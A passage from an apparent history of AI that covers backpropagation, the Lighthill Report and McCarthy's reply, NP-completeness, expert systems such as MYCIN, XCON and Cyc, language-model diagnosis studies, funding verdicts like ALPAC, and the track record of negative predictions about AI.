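Suppose a network is learning exclusive-or and both inputs are 1, so *t* = 0. With *y* = 0.7, *h* = 0.6 and *v* = −0.5, the result is 0.7 × 0.21 × (−0.5) × 0.24 × 1, or about −0.018. The minus sign means that a slightly larger *w* would reduce the error. The output is too high, and a larger *w* makes this hidden unit more active, which pushes the output down. The program adjusts the other connections in the same way.

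Several people independently worked out versions of backpropagation, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. In an early experiment, a small network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of the four cases. Papert asked whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He reasonably wanted a theory of which tasks such networks would learn quickly. He also called the story of powerful new network mechanisms "seriously exaggerated", but the following decades proved him wrong about that.

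Back-propagation did not provide the general learning theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought might be found. It adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it can stop where every small change would increase the error, even though much better weights exist. Researchers found by experiment that large networks usually learn well anyway.

### Lighthill's survey

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman asked an outsider, James Lighthill, for his opinion. Lighthill was a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics best known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and stressed that his survey, dated July 1972, was a "highly personal view". The council published it with replies from four other scientists in what is now known as the *Lighthill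 Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was *advanced automation*, such as machines that read print or work out the structure of chemicals. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system. Category B, named for both *building robots* and the *bridge* between A and C, included programs that played chess or moved toy blocks. He thought this work was worthwhile mainly if it helped A and C. He found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C and very little in B, and concluded that AI was hardly a single field.

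James Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments in AI, the failure to recognise what combinatorial explosion implies for programs with a large store of knowledge. His best example was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped that a program could start from axioms and find proofs by general logical methods, but the possibilities multiplied so fast that better computers hardly helped.

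Lighthill knew that programs could do better with *heuristics*, but he took the word to mean stored human experience and credited the improvement to the people who had supplied it. He wrote that in chess "the intelligence contribution is human", while the computer offered speed and reliability. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already a counterexample, because it improved its own scoring of positions through play, as AlphaZero later did.

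He forecast that AI would break up over the next 25 years. He expected work in A and C to succeed where researchers learned the details of a particular application or of the nervous system, and general-purpose robots to keep disappointing and lose prestige, then money. He also reported a general view that nobody would, in the twentieth century, build a broad system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. He refused to speculate beyond the year 2000.

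Most of this was right. Speech, vision and language research became largely separate fields, and the broad learning systems Lighthill doubted arrived only in the 2020s. Some of the scientists who wrote to him in 1972 were much less accurate. They suggested that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might appear in the 1980s. Lighthill's predictions about particular tasks were worse. He thought reading handwriting was "completely out of reach", but banks had machines that read handwritten cheques before his 25 years were up. He also thought combinatorial explosion would limit programs that learned from many speakers to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, but by 1997 people were dictating letters to home computers.

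### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, is a device for reducing it. Lighthill had therefore presented a problem the field was already working on as a discovery that undermined it. McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. Researchers could also know about the problem without being able to solve it, so his reply showed only that Lighthill's argument was incomplete.

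McCarthy's other main complaint was that the categories left no place for what he considered AI's real subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, whether the solver is an animal or a machine. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made a similar point in his reply to Lighthill and proposed that B should stand for basic research.

The two men also disagreed about what counted as a fair comparison. Lighthill praised a conventionally engineered automatic landing system for aircraft that performed better than human pilots. McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway. He said that landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would need AI.

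McCarthy also criticized his own field for its "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and writes a paper reporting it without explaining how the program works or what anyone can learn from it.

### The worst case and the typical case

Computer scientists were then developing a precise way to discuss such obstacles. In 1971 Stephen Cook published a theorem about *satisfiability*, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, but checking any one is easy. Cook showed that every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check can be translated into satisfiability. A problem is called *NP-complete* if its own solutions are easy to check and every other such problem can be translated into it. Thousands of NP-complete problems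 are now known, including many in scheduling and planning.

If someone found a method that solved every satisfiability problem in a number of steps that grew no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length, such as its square or cube, then all those other problems would have fast methods too. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, every method will be slow on some formulas, but those formulas could be common or rare in practice. A delivery firm, for example, only needs a program that quickly plans the routes it actually has to plan.

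Modern satisfiability solvers exploit this gap. Suppose a formula with 100 variables includes three conditions: if A is true then B is true, if B is true then C is true, and A and C are not both true. A solver guesses that A is true. B and C must then be true as well, which breaks the third condition. The solver records that A is false, which eliminates half of the 10³⁰ combinations after one guess. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, and some of their formulas have millions of variables. These formulas contain many chains of conditions that a solver can follow in the same way.

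The bad cases still exist, and some of them look easy. One is a formula asserting that 21 pigeons can sit in 20 holes with no two sharing. It has only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and is obviously impossible to satisfy. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that, with the form of reasoning standard solvers use, the number of steps needed to show this grows exponentially with the number of holes. Programmers can add a rule for counting, which handles this formula but leaves others hard.

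In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Developers now train networks with hundreds of billions of connections. They use smooth units, accept a small error instead of requiring a perfect fit, and make the networks so large that many different settings work well.

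## What did the collapse of expert systems show?

Lighthill had expected AI to succeed where researchers learned the details of one application. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University was already working on that principle, building rule-based programs known as expert systems. Companies bought many of them in the 1980s, but the market had collapsed by the early 1990s. The collapse showed that hand-written rules had failed, but some critics concluded more broadly that no machine can exercise expert judgement.

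### How a chain of rules reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives an English version of one rule, under which MYCIN chose from five drugs if the bacterium was *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol rated highest. Another rule helped identify the bacterium: if it is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

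MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify the bacterium, so it looked up the rules that could do so. Those rules required the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen, which the program requested from the doctor. A doctor who typed WHY got the rule that had prompted the question. The part of the program that linked the rules contained no medical knowledge. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls it the inference engine, and programmers could use it with rules about a different subject.

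The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*. For evidence *e* that supports a hypothesis *h*, it is roughly

(*P*(*h* | *e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*)),

the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a doctor thought *Bacteroides* 20 percent likely before the tests and 68 percent likely afterwards, the factor is (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.6. A second rule of strength 0.5 then removes half of the doubt that is left, which brings the total to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

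This arithmetic works only when few rules apply. Nine rules of strength 0.4 give 1 − 0.6⁹, or about 0.99, even if several reflect the same fever. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a 1984 book on MYCIN by its developers, admits that their attempt to derive the method from probability theory was flawed. The method worked well enough for choosing antibiotics because the program only had to sort possibilities into likely and unlikely.

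### The test against Stanford's doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked the cases from hospital records. Five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers entered into MYCIN. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten sets, without knowing who had written each one or that a computer had taken part.

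| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most evaluators approved | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

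MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the safe conclusion is that it matched the specialists. It also prescribed sparingly. The doctors who treated the patients had used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, but one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

The test was fair to the program but put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they had to work from a summary without seeing the patient. Someone else had already decided which facts to write down, and making that decision is a good part of a doctor's skill.

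### Why doctors never used MYCIN

MYCIN never entered routine care, for reasons its developers called mundane. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, a doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. A consultation typically involved 50 or 60 questions and could take an hour when the machine was busy. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. Active work on the program ended in 1978, and within five years new drugs had made its knowledge badly out of date.

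The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy and avoided most of these problems. Doctors entered the data on a screen that looked like the paper form they already had to fill in, which took five to seven minutes. A Stanford clinic began using the program in May 1981. The keyboard and the questions were therefore part of what kept MYCIN out of hospitals, and a better design could fix them.

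MYCIN also had gaps in its rules that a better way of entering data would not have fixed. John McCarthy once entered a sample of amniotic fluid as coming from a male patient, and the program accepted it. Its developers had written a rule that men are not pregnant, but they had not connected that rule to the source of a sample.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The best-known commercial system was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered computers from a long list of parts, and often left out something essential or combined parts that didn't work together. XCON corrected each order and drew diagrams of how its 90 or so components fitted together. McDermott (1981) notes in *R1* that the system needed little search because its rules usually determined the next step. DEC's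 factories used it regularly from January 1980, and the company claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM puts the first release of R1 at 480 rules. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), Polit, a DEC employee, puts the number at delivery at about 750 and says it had since grown to 2,500. By 1987 the program had 6,200 rules, and DEC was changing about half of them every year, since every new product could require new rules. DEC's engineers had needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the program.

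By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, these employees would have cost less than $12 million a year, so the systems were a good investment if the claimed savings were anywhere near correct. But few companies had a problem that expensive. Haigh says the market collapsed mainly because firms had bought the software to replace scarce experts and then found that they needed other scarce experts to maintain it.

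A rule-based program gets harder to maintain as it grows because its rules affect one another. With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and with 6,200 about 19 million. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits warned in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1987) that new rules often interfered with old ones in unexpected ways. They judged it "difficult, if not impossible" to capture a field as broad as internal medicine in rules. They limited this judgment to rule-based programs, and thought that other kinds might greatly help doctors by 2000.

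Part of the industry failed for a reason unrelated to what expert systems could do. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the language of most AI research. By about 1987, cheaper general-purpose machines could run Lisp well enough, and customers switched to those, which ruined the makers of Lisp machines.

### Getting the knowledge out of people

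MYCIN's developers called obtaining rules "the critical bottleneck". An expert's first version of a rule was usually too general, and the mistakes appeared only when the program ran on real cases. The developers mostly left it to the expert to find the faulty rule in a chain of several. Back-propagation does the equivalent job automatically for a neural network. When specialists disagreed, the Stanford group put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

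Even a complete set of rules would fail on cases its writers hadn't thought of. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper by developers of the Cyc project, gives the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The program has no rule that objects don't get diseases, so it could diagnose a rusty car with a skin disease.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to encode common-sense knowledge by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) presented this knowledge as the remedy for the brittleness of expert systems and the labour of building each program from scratch. Once Cyc had enough of it, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading. Lenat (1995) recalled starting the work "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative".

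This was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) mentions that Cyc's entries included the fact that an apple is not bigger than a person, which is just the sort of fact needed to put a box in the right kind of pen. The headline was premature. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. (Haigh's larger figures, 400 researchers and over $500 million, probably describe the whole industrial consortium that housed Cyc.)

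In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that effort. He was about right on the effort, and his team wrote more than a hundred times the minimum number of rules, yet the program never began to learn by itself as planned. Failure after that much work is much stronger evidence against a method than the failure of an underfunded project. But Cyc was a single, secretive project, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from its particular design.

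### Do experts follow rules?

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, thought the bottleneck had a deeper cause. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that people need rules mainly while they are learning. A beginning driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave, while an experienced driver does it without checking the speed, and often without noticing. The brothers described five stages, from novice to expert, in which people gradually replace rules with an immediate sense of what to do, based on thousands of earlier cases. When a knowledge engineer asks experts for their rules, they can only offer the ones they remember from training. The brothers thought a program built from those rules might become competent but never expert.

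They supported this with a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers that someone read aloud at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He can't have been consciously working through many variations, which fits the brothers' account, but his brain may still have been applying rules he was unaware of.

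Feigenbaum believed that experts have such rules and that a patient interviewer can recover them. According to Haigh, he still maintains that a few hundred well-chosen rules are enough to match a first-rate professional. His best evidence is MYCIN, which used fewer than 500 rules and matched specialists. But choosing drugs for meningitis, as MYCIN did, is a very small part of medicine, and XCON needed thousands of rules just to assemble computers. MYCIN's developers also tried using its rules to teach students, and found that the rules made poor lessons because they left out the reasons behind them.

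The Dreyfus brothers were mostly right about rules. Hand-written rules are still useful in narrow areas where people have already agreed on the rules, such as tax software and warnings about drug interactions, but nobody has extended them to a whole profession. Wyatt cites a review of 68 trials of computer aids for doctors, in which 33 of the 45 aids for treatment or prevention improved care, but only one of the five for diagnosis did.

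But their argument was about how people become experts. It counts against machines in general only if the only way to program them is to write rules. A system that learns from huge numbers of examples may acquire something like an expert's sense of a situation without anyone stating a rule.

### Diagnosis by language models

Language models now outscore doctors on many written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises that begin with a short description. The doctor or program must then decide what to ask and which tests to order, and each test has a price. A system in which OpenAI's o3 model played a panel of doctors found the right diagnosis in up to 85.5 percent of cases. Twenty-one experienced physicians averaged 20 percent on a subset of the cases. The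 comparison favors the system, because the physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. The study does show that a program can choose its own questions, whereas MYCIN's developers had to arrange its questions in advance.

In *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors the ordinary hospital notes on 76 emergency patients in Boston. At the first stage, when the notes contained the least information, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 67 percent of the patients, against 55 and 50 percent for the doctors. The gap narrowed as more information came in. As in the MYCIN study, the judges didn't know which answers were the machine's. The notes were much rougher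 than MYCIN's summaries, although a nurse or doctor had still examined the patient and written them.

A program can do well on records and still fail to help in a clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the largest early test with real patients, in which OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians, chosen at random, had a language model that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in this group. In the early 1980s, MYCIN's developers had proposed a similar program that would interrupt only when it had a clearly better plan.

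The study did not establish that the model helped patients recover. Slightly fewer patients in the group with the model said they had not improved, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Clinicians ignored many of the warnings until Penda coached them. Because a clinician made every decision, the results can't show how safe the model would be on its own.

Patients who consult a model directly may benefit much less. In a randomised study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, and did no better than a control group that used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Many left out important symptoms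 or didn't pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions.

Outside medicine, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals compared the results with a human expert's work without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons, and a newer model reached about 71 percent before the end of the year. Each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client needs first.

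## Did negative verdicts slow the research down?

A negative verdict can look right for decades because it stopped the work that would have refuted it. For example, a committee reports that machines can't translate, agencies withdraw their money, and ten years later machines still can't translate. This explanation holds only if the verdict caused the funding cut and the abandoned work had a real chance of success. Historians can look for the cause of a cut in letters and budgets, but it is much harder to establish whether the lost work would have succeeded.

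### Machine translation after ALPAC

The 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years, according to Hutchins. Researchers remained nervous for just as long, and a panel at a 1984 computational linguistics conference discussed whether another ALPAC might be coming.

But several machine translation projects had ended before ALPAC reported. The universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and the Georgetown group, which gave the famous 1954 demonstration, received no funding after 1963. Two members of the committee, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation themselves and lost faith in it. After the report, Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and the Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Research was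 already declining gradually, and the report seems to have made the decline rapid.

The sums were also smaller than people remember. If Hutchins is right that the research cost $12 to $13 million over ten years, the whole country was spending about $1.25 million a year. Funders remembered ALPAC's criticism better than the advice of its chairman, John Pierce, who wanted the government to spend at least twice that amount on computer research into language. He also wanted the work done on a large scale, because experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive".

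### Speech recognition after Pierce's letter

*Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech group, describes Pierce's 1969 letter against speech recognition as even more damaging than ALPAC. Over the next decade or so, most other American companies and universities either stayed out of the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising a few separate words from one speaker.

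Bell Labs stopped its speech research. Furui recalls that it resumed some years later, when the researcher Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT, which had been working on speech since the late 1960s. Furui blames Pierce's letter for the gap. But McCarthy, in his reply, treated the halt as something Pierce had already ordered, so the letter may have defended that decision rather than prompted it.

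Elsewhere the letter had less effect than Liberman suggests. ARPA started its five-year speech programme only two years later. IBM set up its own group in early 1972, for a reason unrelated to Pierce. Jelinek, who led the group, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM feared computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer, and somebody pointed out that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power.

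A longer gap in government funding came after ARPA's speech programme ended in 1976. The agency, by then called DARPA, did not start another until 1986. It's hard to blame a seven-year-old letter for this, especially since the Harpy program had just met ARPA's targets.

Pierce's criticism shaped the new programme, whose manager, Charles Wayne, introduced the shared tests. Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid the "glamour and deceit" Pierce had complained about. Many researchers said the constant tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests documented gradual progress, which helped DARPA justify funding the work for decades. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

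### Lighthill and the disputed winter of the 1970s

Many accounts blame James Lighthill's 1973 report for the first *AI winter*, a sharp fall in funding for and interest in AI that lasted from 1974 to 1980. Alan Bundy, who had joined the University of Edinburgh as a young AI researcher in 1971, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Lighthill's report led to a drastic reduction in funding across the world.

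Thomas Haigh disputes in Communications of the ACM that negative verdicts slowed the research. He found that SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 23 percent a year over that period, up from about 19 percent a year between 1969 and 1973. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, when one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

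These figures measure interest rather than funding, and they count a student's membership the same as a laboratory director's. Haigh accepts that a few elite American laboratories may have suffered. Their staff and graduates later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, which could explain why people remember a winter. He also offers a different cause for any losses, a 1973 law in which Congress, worried that the military had too much power over universities, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. An American laboratory that lost its grant in 1974 may have lost it because of this law, and Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill had any effect abroad.

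The damage in Britain is well documented. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Jim Howe, who led the university's AI department for almost twenty years, describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. By 1973 the university had a robot, Freddy II, that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them. Howe lists the department's main work over the next ten years as automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation. Robotics reappears in his account only after 1983, when the government's Alvey programme brought new money for information technology and the academic staff grew from 4 to 15.

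Yet Howe puts only part of the blame on Lighthill. The founders of AI at Edinburgh had disagreed from the start about what the subject was for, and one of them, Richard Gregory, left in 1970. The Science Research Council asked for the review because of these quarrels. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Haigh goes further and says that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from the laboratory of Donald Michie, the founder who cared most about robots.

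Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, also finds that the council steered the supposedly independent review in its early stages. But he traces the criticism to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill once delayed a paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers could follow it. That belief would explain why Lighthill approved only of AI that helped industry or brain science.

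If Agar is right, the review was more a judgement about which research deserves public money than a forecast that later success could refute, so a better robot might not have changed Lighthill's mind. The principle didn't clearly count against Michie, though. He and Howe had founded a company in 1969 to sell the programming language their group had developed, and Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about the group's commercial work.

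Lighthill never accepted that he had done harm. In 1982 he wrote that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He was partly right, because the reorganised department produced a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced a large Japanese computing project. But others thought the department was too small. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had endorsed Lighthill's conclusions in 1973, co-wrote a review in October 1982 that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

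### The slump after 1987

No committee's verdict set off the deepest slump. In 1984, when companies were rushing to buy expert systems, Drew McDermott of Yale University warned a conference that inflated expectations could end in disaster. He imagined that within five years the military's autonomous vehicles would fail, the start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people already called this possibility the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

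In 1983, DARPA started a large programme on the assumption that existing methods for vision, language and expert judgement were ready to use and needed only better hardware. At the end of 1987, it abandoned the programme's self-driving vehicle. The expert-system market collapsed soon afterwards. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a slump of two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

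Counting uses of the phrase "artificial intelligence" exaggerates the decline in research, because researchers who worked on neural networks often called their subject "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. American universities also taught more AI. In 1991, the ACM's model curriculum included AI and robotics among the ten subjects that every computer science student should study.

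Optimists were at least as much to blame for this slump as sceptics. They had promised results that symbolic programs couldn't produce, and the disappointment hurt the field more than Lighthill's report had.

### What more money could have achieved

IBM's speech group comes closest to an experiment on this question, because a rich company funded it through the years when other funders had stopped. By 1984 its program recognised 5,000 words almost as fast as people spoke them, but users had to train it to their own voices and pause after every word. Dictation at normal speed did not reach home computers until 1997, 25 years after IBM started. Pierce's letter therefore explains only a small part of the delay.

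One obstacle was the shortage of text. IBM's program predicted each word from the two before it, and a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000 = 125 billion runs of three words. A text of 100 million words, enormous for the time, contains less than 0.1 percent of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but many are ordinary English, and a program that gave them a probability of zero would always get them wrong. IBM's researchers therefore combined three estimates:

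*P*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) = *a* × *f*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + *b* × *f*(*w*₃ | *w*₂) + *c* × *f*(*w*₃),

where *f* is how often the word occurred in the text after the two previous words, after the last one, or overall, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose someone dictates "revised parking memo", which never occurs in the text. If "memo" follows "parking" 2 percent of the time and makes up 0.1 percent of all words, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0 + 0.006 + 0.0001 = 0.0061. The phrase is now possible, but the estimate ignores the word "revised". Only more text could improve it.

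In 1966 Pierce said that researchers needed a large enough body of text to encounter the real problems. In 1987 Jelinek persuaded DARPA that the United States needed a shared national collection of language data, and the University of Pennsylvania became its home. An agency could have funded such a collection years earlier, although typing in text was slow and expensive before most documents were electronic.

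Faster computers were harder to buy. In 1979 a Bell Labs program with a 127-word vocabulary took five times as long to process speech as the speaker took to say it. Ten years later, according to AT&T (2013), a system with 132 words responded almost immediately. The slowness mattered more for products than for research, since a scientist can wait five hours for an hour of speech to be processed, while a caller booking a flight needs a prompt reply. According to the magazine of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, later breakthroughs in language technology were due to larger data collections and faster computers as well as DARPA's long-term funding.

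Researchers might also have spent extra money on the wrong methods. Liberman recalls that by 1972 most people working on language had dropped statistical methods, partly because of Chomsky's work on grammar. A professor at one AI laboratory told his students, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." A generous translation budget in 1970 would probably have paid for more hand-written rules.

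The translation program SYSTRAN shows what such rules could achieve with continued support. Its creator, Peter Toma, had left the Georgetown project in 1962, and one of the poor samples that ALPAC printed probably came from a forerunner of SYSTRAN. The US Air Force began using SYSTRAN in 1970, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. It was useful for getting the gist of a document, but even after decades of work on its rules, it did not match a good human translator. In Canada, a program called METEO began translating public weather forecasts from English into French in 1977. Its translations needed little correction because forecasts use few words and a few fixed patterns.

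Research also continued in Japan and elsewhere in Europe, where ALPAC had no authority over budgets, and nobody there achieved good general translation before statistical and neural methods arrived. ALPAC may well have kept the United States from developing some useful products like METEO. The claim that it delayed translation of today's quality is conjecture, and the experience of other countries counts against it.

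The same distinction applies to neural networks, which Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* helped to drive out of the textbooks. Researchers could not have built AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, in the 1970s on any budget. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, could do at most 160 million a second, so it would have needed about a century. The million labelled photographs AlexNet learned from did not exist either.

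Small neural networks could have been trained much earlier than they were. Paul Werbos described the calculation behind back-propagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, twelve years before it became well known. In 1989, Bell Labs published a network for reading postcodes that took three days to train on a workstation much slower than a Cray-1. Someone with Werbos's method and a good set of scanned digits might have built a similar reader around 1980. This is the most plausible case of a negative verdict helping to cause a long delay, but it is a conjecture, because nobody knows whether researchers would have noticed the thesis if Minsky and Papert had never written their book.

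## How often have negative predictions about AI been wrong?

People mostly remember the negative predictions about AI that turned out wrong, which can make such predictions look far less reliable than they are. Suppose experts publish 1,000 negative predictions and 100 turn out wrong. If people retell half of the wrong ones and 1 percent of the right ones, they will remember 50 wrong predictions and 9 right ones. Someone who knows only those 59 will think that such predictions fail about 85 percent of the time, when the true rate is 10 percent.

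Most predictions about AI are forgotten, and hardly anyone now remembers two that Herbert Gelernter described in 1960. Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved theorems in school geometry, recalled that the dominant opinion in 1957 had been that no such machine would exist by 1960. He added that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Dreyfus quoted this passage because the forecast for 1963 had failed, but the negative opinion of 1957 had failed too.

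The wording of a prediction also affects the count. "Not within ten years" can be judged right or wrong by a known date. Without a mathematical proof, "never" can be refuted but not confirmed, so anyone who counts only the settled cases will find that every "never" was wrong. A deadline, by contrast, puts an optimistic forecast at a disadvantage, because the forecast fails when the date passes even if the machine arrives a year later.

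### Simon's four predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. His prediction about chess became famous, but the other three are just as useful for comparing optimists with sceptics.

| Simon's prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old question in algebra, though its importance is debatable |
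| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Disputed. In 1997 an audience took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Has not happened, though computer models are common |

Early claims that the theorem prediction had come true proved wrong when checked. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby announced that Gelernter's program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around AD 300. The prediction had certainly come true by October 2026, when AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

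A sceptic who said in 1957 that none of the four would happen within ten years would have been right about all of them, but one who said they would never happen would have been wrong about at least two.

### Collections of old predictions

The best-known attempt to replace anecdotes with data is a list of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, soon enough to make the work seem important but late enough that nobody will check during the predictor's career. They also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from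 death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction, so several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong agreed and sorted the predictions again. This time, 54 percent of predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI placed its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. People who think human-level AI is near are probably more likely to choose to work on it.

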